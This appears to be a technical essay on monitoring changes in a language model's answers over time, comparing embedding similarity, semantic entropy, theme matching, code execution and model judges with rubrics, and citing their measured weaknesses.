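| Sentence | MPNet | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is a hoax. | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| There is no doubt that global warming is real. | 0.78 | 0.85 |
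| A sentence calling the evidence for warming insufficient | 0.72 | 0.58 |

Under the original model, the flat contradiction (the "hoax" sentence) scores higher than the emphatic agreement, so no threshold could accept the agreement and reject the contradiction.

Cao found the same fault in newer models. One test compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation higher, and the ninth scored the two equally. The negation's scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.97. Cao then took a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and negated one sentence in each pair by adding or removing a "not". For pairs rated nearly equivalent, MPNet scored the paraphrase above the negation 71% of the time, and eight newer models averaged 77%. For pairs rated only roughly equivalent, the negation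 scored higher slightly more than half the time. Two chatbot answers that share a position but give different reasons are probably more like the roughly equivalent pairs than like close paraphrases.

Embedding similarity can also miss opposition expressed without a "not". In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) gave embedding models a claim and an instruction to find arguments for or against it, then ranked a collection of arguments by cosine similarity. For a claim with *R* suitable arguments, they checked the top *R* results. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large recent model, 39.7% of these results were about the right claim but argued the wrong side. They also deleted words from the claim and instruction one at a time to measure how much the similarity changed. The words of the claim accounted for about three-quarters of the change. Deleting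 a word such as "supporting" raised the similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average.

Embedding models are even worse at distinguishing numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) paired each of 1,000 financial questions with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. A model succeeded if it placed the correct answer closer to the question. Across number formats, 13 models averaged 54%, where guessing would give 50%. MPNet scored 51.5% on the original whole-number questions. The best result for any model and format was 74.2%, for numbers such as 0.8. This test is harder than noticing that two numbers differ, because the embedding has to reflect that 20 is more than 15 and 5 is not. Still, an observer could not rely on these models to catch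 a bird flu answer that changed an incubation period from 2 days to 20.

These failures greatly weaken the signal a monitor needs to detect. Suppose two answers about the rush-hour charge have an average cosine of 0.90 if they take the same position and 0.85 if they take opposite ones, which is a generous gap given the results above. If support falls from 70% of runs in January to 40% in June, two January answers agree 58% of the time, so *B* is 0.58 × 0.90 + 0.42 × 0.85 = 0.879. A January answer and a June answer agree 46% of the time, so *C* is 0.873. The majority advice has reversed, but the average similarity has fallen by only 0.006. The discrepancy *B* + *L* − 2*C* is 0.009, whereas it would be 0.18 if correctly labelled positions were compared instead.

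The bird flu scores could hide a minority of dangerous answers in the same way. If 27 of 30 answers said the cooked meat was safe and 3 said it wasn't, 81 of the 435 pairs would contradict each other. With the same assumed gap, the published score would fall by less than 0.005.

### Format and length

A change in layout can easily move the score more than that. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked models to make decisions in everyday student situations, described in Korean, and repeated each prompt ten times. Their score was the mean similarity to the centroid. They wanted to know whether models became more consistent when told to separate facts, assumptions and emotional signals before deciding. (One of them has applied for patents on the technique.) Twelve recent models gave these averages:

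| Answer format | Separated facts, assumptions and emotions | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | No | 0.960 |
| JSON | No | 0.977 |
| Free text | Yes | 0.981 |
| JSON | Yes | 0.985 |

The JSON answers all contained the same field names and brackets, which could have raised their similarity without making their content more alike. So Lee and Park removed the field names and punctuation and computed the embeddings again. The gain from JSON alone disappeared, but answers that separated the three kinds of information still scored 0.980, against 0.960 for free text. This supported their main result, but it also showed that format alone had raised similarity by 0.017, nearly three times the fall in the rush-hour example.

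They didn't apply the correction everywhere. In a further experiment, they had the same models fill in JSON fields that had irrelevant names, such as colour, animal and weather. Similarity rose from 0.952 to 0.962, which they attributed to the structure helping the models. But they calculated these scores from the raw answers, including the field names, so the same artefact may explain some or all of the rise.

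Lee and Park also found that decisions could change often even when similarity was high. When the irrelevant fields were time, place, participant, activity and object, similarity was again 0.962, but 42% of decisions changed, compared with 8% for free text. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash its own earlier answer as context, it made a different decision 82% of the time, although the new answers had a similarity score of 0.967.

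Length matters because one embedding represents the whole answer. If an answer spends 300 words on how a congestion charge works and one sentence on whether to introduce one, reversing that sentence leaves nearly all of the content unchanged. Embedding models also limit input length. MPNet by default discards everything after the first 384 tokens, so unless an observer splits long answers into pieces, a recommendation in the last paragraph may not affect the score. Conversely, an update that shortens answers and removes bullet points, as OpenAI described its May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, could lower the similarity to a baseline without changing any recommendation.

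### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

A monitoring program might raise an alarm whenever similarity to the baseline falls below 0.85. On the bird flu questions, GPT-5's raw repeatability ranged from 0.74 for the question about reduced testing to 0.93 for the one about breastfeeding. The alarm would sound constantly on the testing question even if the model had not changed. On the breastfeeding question, similarity could drop by 0.08, a large fall for that question, without triggering the alarm.

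The scale of similarity scores also depends on the embedding model. For sentence pairs that people rated as very dissimilar, most of the models in Cao's study gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family gave scores between 0.6 and 1. Lee and Park found that MiniLM, a small model designed mainly for English, gave their Korean answers similarity scores so close to the top of the scale that their main effect disappeared. The observer therefore has to use one embedding model throughout and set a threshold for each prompt from that prompt's own baseline.

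The ranking of two models can depend on the similarity measure. In *Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for Technical Telecom Question Answering*, Caraus, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) asked two models 105 engineering questions 20 times each and judged consistency by how little the similarity between consecutive answers fluctuated. DeepSeek R1 was more consistent by word overlap, and Gemma 3 by embeddings. However, a model whose answers always differed from each other by the same large amount would also have looked consistent by this method.

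### Can better embeddings fix this?

Embeddings contain information about negation, but cosine similarity gives it little weight. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text half of models that match captions to images. Adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by 31% of the embedding's length. If the length stays the same, the cosine similarity between the original and negated phrases is still about 0.95.

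Cao's remedy is to give more weight in the cosine to the embedding's most useful numbers, without retraining the model. A program finds them from example triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation, by calculating how much each number contributes to ranking the paraphrase above the negation. Cao tried this on a harder test, which asks for the correct paraphrase among three candidates that mix negations with opposites. Guessing would score 33%, and MPNet scored 32%. With weights learned from 200 examples, MPNet reached 45%, while the average of eight newer models rose from 59% to 74%. The best unweighted model, the much larger gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, scored 82%, but another model of similar size scored only 59%, so size alone doesn't ensure a high score.

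Retraining the embedding model has larger effects, including larger losses on other tasks. Truong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences, then trained MPNet to keep "I will probably go" near "I will go" and to push "I will not go" away. One of their tests uses pairs of contrasting queries, each with its own matching document, and the model succeeds only if it ranks the documents correctly for both. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The original MPNet scored 8%, which is below chance, as would happen if it tended to prefer the same document for both queries. The retrained version scored 41%, but its score on grouping texts by topic fell from 43.7 to 36.9.

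Sparacino and colleagues found something similar. When they trained Qwen3-Embedding-8B with wrong-side arguments as the examples to avoid, wrong-side results fell from 39.7% to 2% on held-out arguments from the same collection. But on another set of arguments, results that took the right side of the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. More varied training examples reduced this overcorrection in sufficiently powerful models. The team also tried a *reranker*, a model that processes the request and an argument together instead of embedding them separately. Without special training, it barely helped, leaving 38.5% of results on the wrong side, and adding it to the retrained system undid most of the gain.

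A narrower approach is to look for an answer's stance within an ordinary embedding. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) found that about 20 combinations of an embedding's numbers were enough to recover people's preferences from texts written in public deliberations. An observer could fit similar combinations to answers about the rush-hour charge and ignore the parts of the embedding that reflect layout or style. This would require answers already labelled as for or against the charge.

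## Can answers be grouped and matched by what they assert?

Programs can fairly reliably group short answers by what they assert, and they can handle longer answers that have first been split into parts. Grouping produces counts, which are easier to interpret than similarity scores. For example, "8 of 10 answers supported the rush-hour charge in January and 3 of 10 in June" is clearer than an average cosine similarity of 0.87 between the two samples. But the best-known grouping method reduces its counts to a single number, which can stay the same when the model reverses its advice.

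### Two-way entailment

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The city should charge drivers £5 at rush hour" entails "The city should charge drivers at rush hour", but the second doesn't entail the first because it doesn't mention a price. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed treating two answers as equal in meaning when each entails the other. This test addresses negation, which embeddings handle badly. "The city should introduce the charge" and "The city should not introduce the charge" share almost every word, but neither entails the other.

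Their program groups a sample of answers as follows:

1. It puts the first answer in a group of its own.
2. It takes the next answer and compares it with the first member of each existing group. It places the question in front of both answers, because "Paris" on its own asserts nothing, but "Paris" in reply to "What is the capital of France?" does.
3. A small language model trained to recognise entailment labels each pair "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", once in each direction.
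4. If the label is "entailment" both times, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has placed every answer.

Comparing each answer with only one member per group reduces the number of comparisons. Ten answers need 9 comparisons if they all mean the same and 45 if they all differ. The shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. This is true of meaning but not always of a model's labels, because a model may label answers as equivalent when they differ slightly. Suppose the three answers are "Introduce the charge", "Introduce the charge once the buses improve" and "Wait until the buses improve". If the middle answer comes first, the model might add both of the others to its group. If "Introduce the charge" comes first, "Wait until the buses improve" will probably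 get a separate group. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order of comparison can affect the groups, but found that it rarely mattered for their short factual answers.

### From groups to entropy

Kuhn and colleagues wanted to flag unreliable answers, not to detect change over time. If a model gives several different answers to a factual question, at most one of them can usually be right, so the spread of meanings is a warning. They measure this spread with *semantic entropy*:

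SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*), over every group *c*

where *p*(*c*) is the total probability of the answers in the group. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. If every wording counts separately, the entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Once the program puts the two Paris answers in one group with probability 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.33.

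Many hosted services don't return the probabilities that this calculation needs. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore also tests a version that uses each group's share of the sampled answers instead, and it worked about as well. With ten answers, this version ranges from 0, when all ten mean the same, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all ten differ in meaning.

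Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, sampling ten answers to each question. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790, which means that a question the model got wrong had a higher semantic entropy than one it got right about 79% of the time. Entropy calculated without grouping by meaning had an AUC of 0.691. The method works best on what they call *confabulations*, errors that change arbitrarily from run to run. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might sometimes name the right variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. If a model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, the entropy is 0, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help in that case.

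### How often is the grouping wrong?

To check the grouping, Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 examples from each of two question sets. The program's output matched their labels on 92.7% of the trivia examples and about 95% of those based on a supplied passage. These answers were sampled at moderate temperatures. At a temperature of 1.5, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words, and accuracy on 100 examples fell to 61%.

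A program that groups answers by meaning may hide a change if it merges answers that differ. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports that, in an audit of 200 pairs merged by an entailment model, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. On the study's two sets of short answers, grouping by entailment was also 1.1 to 2.6 points worse at predicting errors than checking whether the normalised texts matched. The simpler check may be enough when answers are only a few words long.

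If the program splits answers that agree, it can make a stable model look erratic. This seems to be the more common problem when answers vary in length. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, for example "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.29, where 1 would mean full agreement. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a case in which nearly all the answers named Canberra as the capital of Australia, but several added invented history or statistics. The short answers didn't entail those additions, so the entropy was near its maximum. The remedy was to extract a brief answer from each response and group the brief answers.

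The same project found that placing the question in front of each answer, as Kuhn and colleagues do, made its entailment model reject even nearly identical answers. The model had been trained on ordinary sentences and had not seen that format. But Hoche and colleagues trained a model on question-and-answer pairs, and it did slightly better with the question than without it. An observer should therefore test the chosen model and format on a few dozen hand-labelled pairs before relying on them.

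Their trained model groups answers using a specialised embedding instead of entailment. They sampled answers to factual questions from Llama-3.1-8B, used another model to mark them right or wrong, and trained the embedding model to place right answers close together and wrong ones far from them. Grouping answers this way raised the average AUC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 across 18 combinations of models and datasets, and cut the comparison time per question from 1.18 seconds to 0.03. These AUC scores measure how well entropy predicts errors, so they are only indirect evidence about the groups. The training also assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That is reasonable when the question is what the capital of Australia is, but not when it is whether a city should charge drivers, because "correct" has no agreed meaning there. A monitor of advice would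 need training pairs labelled by the position each answer takes.

Two other proposals use ordinary embeddings. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) argues that two-way entailment gives only a yes-or-no result, so it can separate two accurate descriptions of heating ice because they order the information differently. It averages the cosine similarities between answers instead of grouping them. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) keeps the groups but forms them from embeddings. Both methods avoid many false splits, but embeddings are only weakly sensitive to contradiction.

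Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched. Their program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and so treated the model as uncertain. Whether that is a mistake depends on the observer's purpose, as does any decision about which answers take the same position. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical answers, counts two answers as equal if they share a core clinical idea, such as the same diagnosis or class of drug. An observer comparing answers collected on two dates should write such a rule down before seeing the later ones. Otherwise the observer could easily count "Yes, provided the buses improve first" as support in January and as something else in June.

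### Why entropy misses a reversal

Suppose an observer asks a model about the rush-hour charge ten times in January and ten times in June, and the program groups every answer correctly:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Support the charge | 8 | 0 |
| Neutral | 2 | 2 |
| Oppose the charge | 0 | 8 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model has reversed its advice, but the entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or 0.50 nats, on both dates, because the formula depends only on the sizes of the groups and not on what the answers assert. A fall in entropy would be just as ambiguous, since the model could have become more consistent in its old position or in a new one. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe measures of this kind as indicators of semantic diversity. Monitoring requires tracking which meanings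 the model expresses as well as how diverse they are.

The groups must still be matched across dates. The simplest way is to pool all twenty answers, group them by what they assert, and then count how many in each group came from each date. The total variation distance between the two dates is then (0.8 + 0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8. A permutation test can check whether chance would explain this difference. Of the 184,756 ways to divide the twenty answers into two sets of ten, only 252 give a distance this large, so the p-value is about 0.001.

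The observer should shuffle the answers before grouping them. If the January answers always go first, they will be the first members of most groups, and the June answers will be put through a comparison that most January answers were not. The permutation test would then be unfair, because it assumes that the dates did not affect the grouping.

Alternatively, the program can group each date's answers separately and then compare one representative from each January group with one from each June group. This takes fewer comparisons, but a single mistake affects an entire group. If eight January answers and eight June answers all support the charge, and the program fails to match their representatives, it will report that support has disappeared and a new position has replaced it.

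Pooling doesn't prevent every false alarm. Suppose an update in March makes the answers shorter without changing the advice. The long January answers entail the short June ones, but the June answers don't entail the extra details in the January ones, so the June answers would form new groups. The test would then show a large and statistically significant change of position. Reading a few answers from any group that appears on only one date would usually reveal the mistake.

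A group can also be new to the observer without being new to the model. If a model takes some position in 5% of runs, ten January answers will miss it 60% of the time. McCabe and colleagues compare this to ecologists estimating how many species they have not yet seen. A standard estimate, called Good–Turing, puts the probability that the next answer belongs to an unseen group at

*f*₁/*n*

where *n* is the number of answers and *f*₁ is the number of groups containing only one. If two of the ten January answers are in groups of their own, then about 20% of later answers should fall into new groups even if nothing has changed. Missing groups also make the entropy of a small sample too low on average. When McCabe and colleagues corrected for them, estimates from ten answers came closer to those from 100 answers for all five models and four datasets they tried. Observers who compare shares should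 collect more than ten runs for the same reason.

### Why long answers have to be split

Answers of several paragraphs almost never entail each other, because each has to support everything in the other. Suppose two answers each contain ten claims, and each claim has a 90% chance of being supported by the other answer. If those chances are independent, all twenty claims are supported only 12% of the time. Most answers would end up in groups of their own, as they would with hashes. Even two answers with two claims each fail the test if both recommend the charge, but one does so to shorten journeys and the other to clean the air.

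Extracting a brief answer first, as in the Canberra case, is enough if the observer cares about one recommendation. If the reasons matter too, a program has to split the answers into claims. Farquhar and colleagues developed a method for this and tried it on 21 short biographies written by GPT-4:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in a biography. This produced 150 claims, of which the researchers judged 45 to be false.
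2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three more times.
4. A program groups those three answers with the original claim and calculates the semantic entropy.
5. It averages the entropies of the six questions to give the claim a score.

The researchers used questions because, when they simply had the model rewrite a sentence, it might describe the person's family in one run and their profession in the next. That variation reflects the order in which the model presents facts, not doubt about any of them.

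The method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true, but each added step can introduce errors. For these texts, the researchers agreed with the list of claims every time. Most errors came from the questions, which sometimes missed the obvious point of a claim. Farquhar and colleagues also relaxed the entailment rule because the entailment model was missing too many matches. They counted two answers as equal if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted it. This rule would be risky for advice, because it might treat "Introduce the charge once the buses improve" as equal to "Introduce the charge", although a council would act on them differently.

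An observer comparing two dates can't copy the procedure as it stands, because it puts new questions to the model. By June, the January model may no longer be available. The observer can instead split the saved answers from both dates, merge claims that mean the same, and count how many answers on each date assert, deny or omit each one. The result might look like this:

| Claim | January: assert / deny / omit | June: assert / deny / omit |
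|---|---|---|
| The city should introduce the charge | 8 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 8 / 2 |
| Journeys would be shorter | 9 / 0 / 1 | 8 / 0 / 2 |
| Low earners would pay most | 3 / 0 / 7 | 9 / 0 / 1 |

Splitting answers into claims shows which claims changed and may suggest a reason for the reversal. But testing 50 claims separately creates 50 chances of a false alarm, so the observer should choose a few important claims in advance. Splitting can also change the meaning. A program might drop the condition from "If the buses improve, the city should introduce the charge" and list it as an unconditional recommendation.

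### Matching themes between runs

Some answers are already divided into separate items. For example, a company might ask a model to read a month of customer complaints and list the main themes, with the number of complaints about each. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) measured how much such lists change when the complaints, the question and the system stay the same.

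A program first matches the themes in two runs. It computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the theme names and discards every pair below 0.82. From the remaining pairs, it chooses the one-to-one matching with the most matches, and breaks ties by total similarity. Because the matching is one-to-one, a broad theme such as "Account problems" can't match both "Login failures" and "Billing errors".

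If the two runs contain *K*₁ and *K*₂ themes and *M* of them match, then

theme churn = 1 − 2*M*/(*K*₁ + *K*₂)

which is 0 if every theme has a match and 1 if none does. *Volume disagreement* covers only the matched themes. If a theme has counts *v*₁ and *v*₂ in the two runs, its disagreement is

|*v*₁ − *v*₂| / max(*v*₁, *v*₂, 1)

and the program averages this over the *M* matches. Suppose two runs return these lists:

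| First run | Complaints | Second run | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | 40 | Delivery delays | 50 |
| Login failures | 25 | Trouble signing in | 25 |
| Billing errors | 20 | Confusing prices | 15 |

If the pairs in the top two rows are similar enough to match and the pair in the last row is not, churn is 1 − 4/6, or 0.33. The matched counts differ by 10/50 and 0/25, so volume disagreement is 0.10. If "Login failures" and "Trouble signing in" fell just below the similarity threshold instead, churn would be 0.67 and volume disagreement 0.20, even though the model's answers would be the same.

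The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 customer-support records. Bagal and colleagues asked three questions, about reasons for feedback, pain points and requested features, ten times each, and compared three designs. The raw design gave the model all the records in one prompt. The hierarchical design split the records into ten batches of 100 and had the model combine the ten results. The grounded design let the model query a fixed *taxonomy*, a stored list of themes to which an earlier process had assigned the records.

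| Design | Theme churn | Volume disagreement | Valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.765 | 0.244 | 30 of 30 |
| Hierarchical | 0.841 | 0.247 | 28 of 30 |
| Grounded in a fixed taxonomy | 0.104 | 0.000 | 28 of 30 |

A churn of 0.765 means that fewer than a quarter of the themes in two raw runs matched. Some of this mismatch probably comes from asking for a short list. If several themes are almost equally common, small differences determine which ones make the top three or five, even though the model may be detecting much the same pattern in the records each time. Breaking the work into batches didn't help.

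The grounded result is less surprising than the size of the gap suggests, because once a theme appears in two runs, its count comes from the same stored assignments and has little opportunity to change. The remaining churn arises because the model still chose which themes to report. Bagal and colleagues also warn that rebuilding the taxonomy could bring the instability back at that stage.

Their churn figures depend heavily on the matching threshold, but their conclusion that the grounded system is more stable does not. They tested thresholds from 0.76 to 0.90 on an earlier experiment, which compared raw runs of Claude Fable 5 with a grounded system running on a different model. With 1,000 records, the raw churn rose from 0.439 at the most lenient threshold to 0.623 at 0.82 and 0.814 at the strictest. The grounded churn was 0.148 throughout, because names taken from a fixed list are nearly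 identical from run to run. A raw churn of 0.623 can't be read as the share of themes that changed, because some are probably the same theme under names that the matcher failed to pair. They did not vary the threshold in the Opus 4.8 experiment, where the raw figure would presumably also change.

The scores also leave out runs that didn't produce a usable answer. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, 196 of the 210 requested answers were valid, including those from runs that tested different prompts. The raw design lost none of its 90 answers, the hierarchical design lost 12 of 90, and the grounded design lost 2 of 30. In the separate test with 5,000 records, only 9 of 15 raw answers from Fable 5 were valid, and the confidence interval for churn ran from 0.197 to 1. Anyone comparing a model's answers from two dates should count invalid answers separately, because a model that starts returning empty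 lists has changed in a way its users will notice.

Bagal and colleagues stress that they measured stability, not correctness. They didn't compare the themes with a reference list or with people's judgements. The grounded system could have made the same mistake in every run, such as filing every complaint about late delivery under "Billing errors", and still had no volume disagreement.

To use churn to compare two dates, an observer has to compare the churn between January and June with the churn within each month. If two January runs already differ by 0.765, even a complete change of themes can raise churn only to 1. A baseline of 0.104 leaves far more room to detect a change, which is a strong argument for fixing the categories in advance. For the rush-hour charge, the categories might be support, conditional support, neutral, opposition and refusal, and a model judge would assign each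 answer to one of them. But a list written in January has no category for a position that first appears in June, so the observer needs an "other" category and has to read the answers assigned to it.

### When the answer is a program

Program code is the easiest kind of answer to compare by what it does, because a computer can run it. Two programs that sort a list may have almost no lines in common and still return the same result for every input. Changing "<" to "<=" adds only one character but can make a program fail. An observer can run both programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs, without an embedding or an entailment model.

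Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, used this method in an early study of repeated answers. They sent each of 829 programming problems to ChatGPT five times at the default temperature of 1 and ran the five programs on the tests supplied with the problem. The last column gives the share of problems on which the five programs didn't all produce the same output for even one test:

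| Problem set | Problems | Average tests per problem | No test with equal outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | 204 | 75.76% |
| APPS | 500 | 80 | 51.00% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 9 | 47.56% |

This is a strict measure, since one program that crashes every time prevents all five from agreeing. Even so, on 39.63% of the HumanEval problems, one of the five programs passed every test and another passed none. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variation without removing it. The models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the method of comparison still applies.

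Ouyang and colleagues compared the programs' outputs as well as the number of tests passed. Two programs can each fail a different half of the tests, so equal pass rates don't show that they behave alike. Comparing outputs also counts two wrong programs as equal if they return the same wrong values, which is what someone checking for changed behaviour wants. The researchers also counted two crashes as the same output if the error messages matched.

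Grouping programs by their outputs avoids two difficulties of grouping prose. If program A gives the same outputs as program B, and B the same as C, then A and C must also match, so the order of comparison doesn't matter. The list of outputs also serves as a label for the group, so groups from January and June can be matched automatically. Anyone who saved the January programs can even add new tests in June and run them on both samples, although the January model is no longer available.

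But the tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Nine tests per problem can easily miss a rare case, such as an empty list or a negative number, and no general procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave the same. Programs with equal outputs may also differ in speed or security. If an update makes a model write code that returns the right records but lets an attacker read the whole database, ordinary tests will put the old and new programs in the same group.

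## Can another language model judge whether the position has changed?

A language model can sort answers by position and follow instructions about which differences to ignore. But it makes mistakes, and if those mistakes change between two dates, the model under study can appear to have changed. An entailment model applies one fixed test to every pair of texts, whereas the observer can tell a *model judge* in ordinary words that length and layout don't matter and that "provided the buses improve first" counts as a condition. The observer then has to check how well the judge follows those instructions.

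### Comparing pairs or labelling single answers

In one design, the judge compares a January answer with a June answer and reports whether they differ in substance. This can catch differences that nobody anticipated. For example, if the June answers still recommend the rush-hour charge but now exempt people who live in the centre, the judge may detect the change even if the categories drawn up in January don't include exemptions.

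As with similarity scores, a comparison between two dates means little without the same comparison within each date. If support falls from 70% in January to 40% at the later date, a perfect judge will find different positions in 54% of pairs across the two dates, but also in 42% of pairs from January alone. With ten answers from each date, comparing every pair takes 190 calls to the judge, and the totals don't show which position gained support.

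When developers revise a prompt, they often compare the old and new outputs in pairs. *The Semantic Diff*, a blog post on tianpan.co, recommends asking a judge which output better satisfies a rubric, arguing that relative judgements are more stable than scores. The post offers no measurements, but *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the idea some support. When GPT-5 scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, so many answers tied. Direct comparisons of 7,000 pairs recovered preferences that the ties had hidden.

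However, picking the better of two answers is a different task from recognising that nothing has changed. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested judges on answers matched in quality. Judges that saw both answers together tended not to declare a tie, while judges that scored them separately often gave identical scores. The judges that compared answers side by side also favoured assertive, wordy or flattering ones, although the prompt limited the assessment to whether the answer followed instructions. A monitor that uses side-by-side comparison could therefore report a change of substance after an update that only made the answers more concise.

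The order of the two answers can also affect the verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models chose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. With GPT-4o-mini, the answer marked "A", which Yagubyan describes as the one shown first, won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions. This figure is hard to interpret because the order was random. If "A" means whichever answer came first, the verdicts of a judge with a steady preference would seem to flip half the time. If "A" means one particular answer, the judge may have chosen it for its content rather than its position. An observer can avoid the ambiguity by submitting every pair in both orders. Whether two answers differ can't depend on which comes first, so if the two verdicts disagree, one of them is wrong.

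Telling the judge which answer is newer also biases it towards that answer. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one answer as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer more often when it was labelled new, by 30 percentage points on everyday factual questions and 16 points on creative writing. The shifts for a Gemini model were 16 and 4 points. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found the same preference and reports that the judges' written explanations greatly understate it, so reading them would not have exposed the problem. "January" and "June" are less extreme labels than 1950 and 2025, but leaving them out has no drawback.

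The other design gives the judge one answer at a time, without its date or the model's name, and asks for a label from a fixed list. The observer shuffles the answers from both dates together, has the judge label them all, and only then sorts the labels by date and counts them. Twenty answers take 20 calls. This suits repeated runs because the counts directly estimate the share of answers taking each position, and a permutation test can compare them. No answer has a place in an order, and the judge has little chance to treat the newer answers differently. (The blinding is imperfect, since a June answer may mention something that happened in May.)

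The labels miss anything the list of categories leaves out, such as the exemption for residents. To find such gaps, the observer can read a few dozen pairs of answers side by side, then add a category and relabel the answers from both dates. If the June answers suggested the new category, the observer needs to test it on fresh runs, because anyone who searches long enough will find some difference between any two samples.

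### A rubric for one question

The instructions that define the labels are a *rubric*. For the question about the rush-hour charge, a short one might look like this:

| Field | Labels | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | For, against, neither, other | Label what the answer recommends that the city do about the charge. Arguments alone are not a recommendation. |
| Strength | Firm, hedged, not applicable | Choose "hedged" if words such as "probably" qualify the recommendation itself. |
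| Conditions | None, or a short description | Record anything that must happen before the city acts. |
| Refusal | None, partial, full | Choose "partial" if the answer discusses the charge but declines to recommend anything, and "full" if it declines to discuss it. |
| Tone | Neutral, enthusiastic, critical | Ignore tone when filling in the other fields. |

"A charge makes sense here, but only once the buses improve" is firmly for the charge, on the condition that the buses improve. "I can't advise on local politics, but shops fear losing trade" is a partial refusal with the direction "neither". An answer that presents both sides as evenly matched also has the direction "neither", but it isn't a refusal. A single scale from "strongly against" to "strongly for" would put the last two answers in the middle and hide a rise in refusals.

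Before reading the June answers, the observer should decide which fields count as substantive. A change in direction, conditions or refusal clearly alters what a reader is told to do, while a change in tone alone does not. Having the judge copy out the sentence it based its direction label on also helps, because a person can then check the label in a few seconds.

### Scales that researchers have used

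Three publications from autumn 2025 used language models as judges to label answers to political or contested questions: Ratnakar and Raghavendra's *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*.

| Study | What the judge assesses | Scale | Judge | Agreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratnakar and Raghavendra | One answer in a conversation of 15 questions | Supportive, critical, balanced or unclear | GPT-4o | Authors reviewed 500 labels but give no formal statistics |
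| Anthropic | Two answers to prompts from opposing sides | Even-handedness, opposing perspectives, refusals | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% with GPT-5 and 94% with Claude Opus 4.1 on even-handedness |
| OpenAI | One answer | Five kinds of bias and an overall score from 0 to 1 | GPT-5 thinking | None |

Ratnakar and Raghavendra questioned three models with web search on 1,180 contested topics, such as vaccine effectiveness and gene editing. Each topic had about 15 questions, some of which asked for counter-evidence. On average, GPT-4o-mini's label changed about nine times per conversation and Gemini-2.5-Flash's about twice. Because the questions followed one another in a single conversation, these counts reflect how models respond to pressure, not how often an identical prompt gets a different answer.

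The labels would also inflate the counts, because the judge's instructions define "supportive" as agreeing with "the premise" and "critical" as disputing it, and the premise can change from one question to the next. Suppose one question's premise is that the charge is a good idea and the next question's is that it is a bad one. A model that favours the charge both times would go from "supportive" to "critical" without changing its position. A rubric avoids this by naming the proposal, for example by asking what the answer "recommends that the city do about the charge".

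The human check is also weak. The main text describes the judge's prompt as designed to ensure 100% agreement with people, based on the 500 reviewed labels, but the appendix reports only "high qualitative agreement" and leaves formal statistics to future work. The two authors apparently reviewed labels that the judge had already assigned, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the answers independently.

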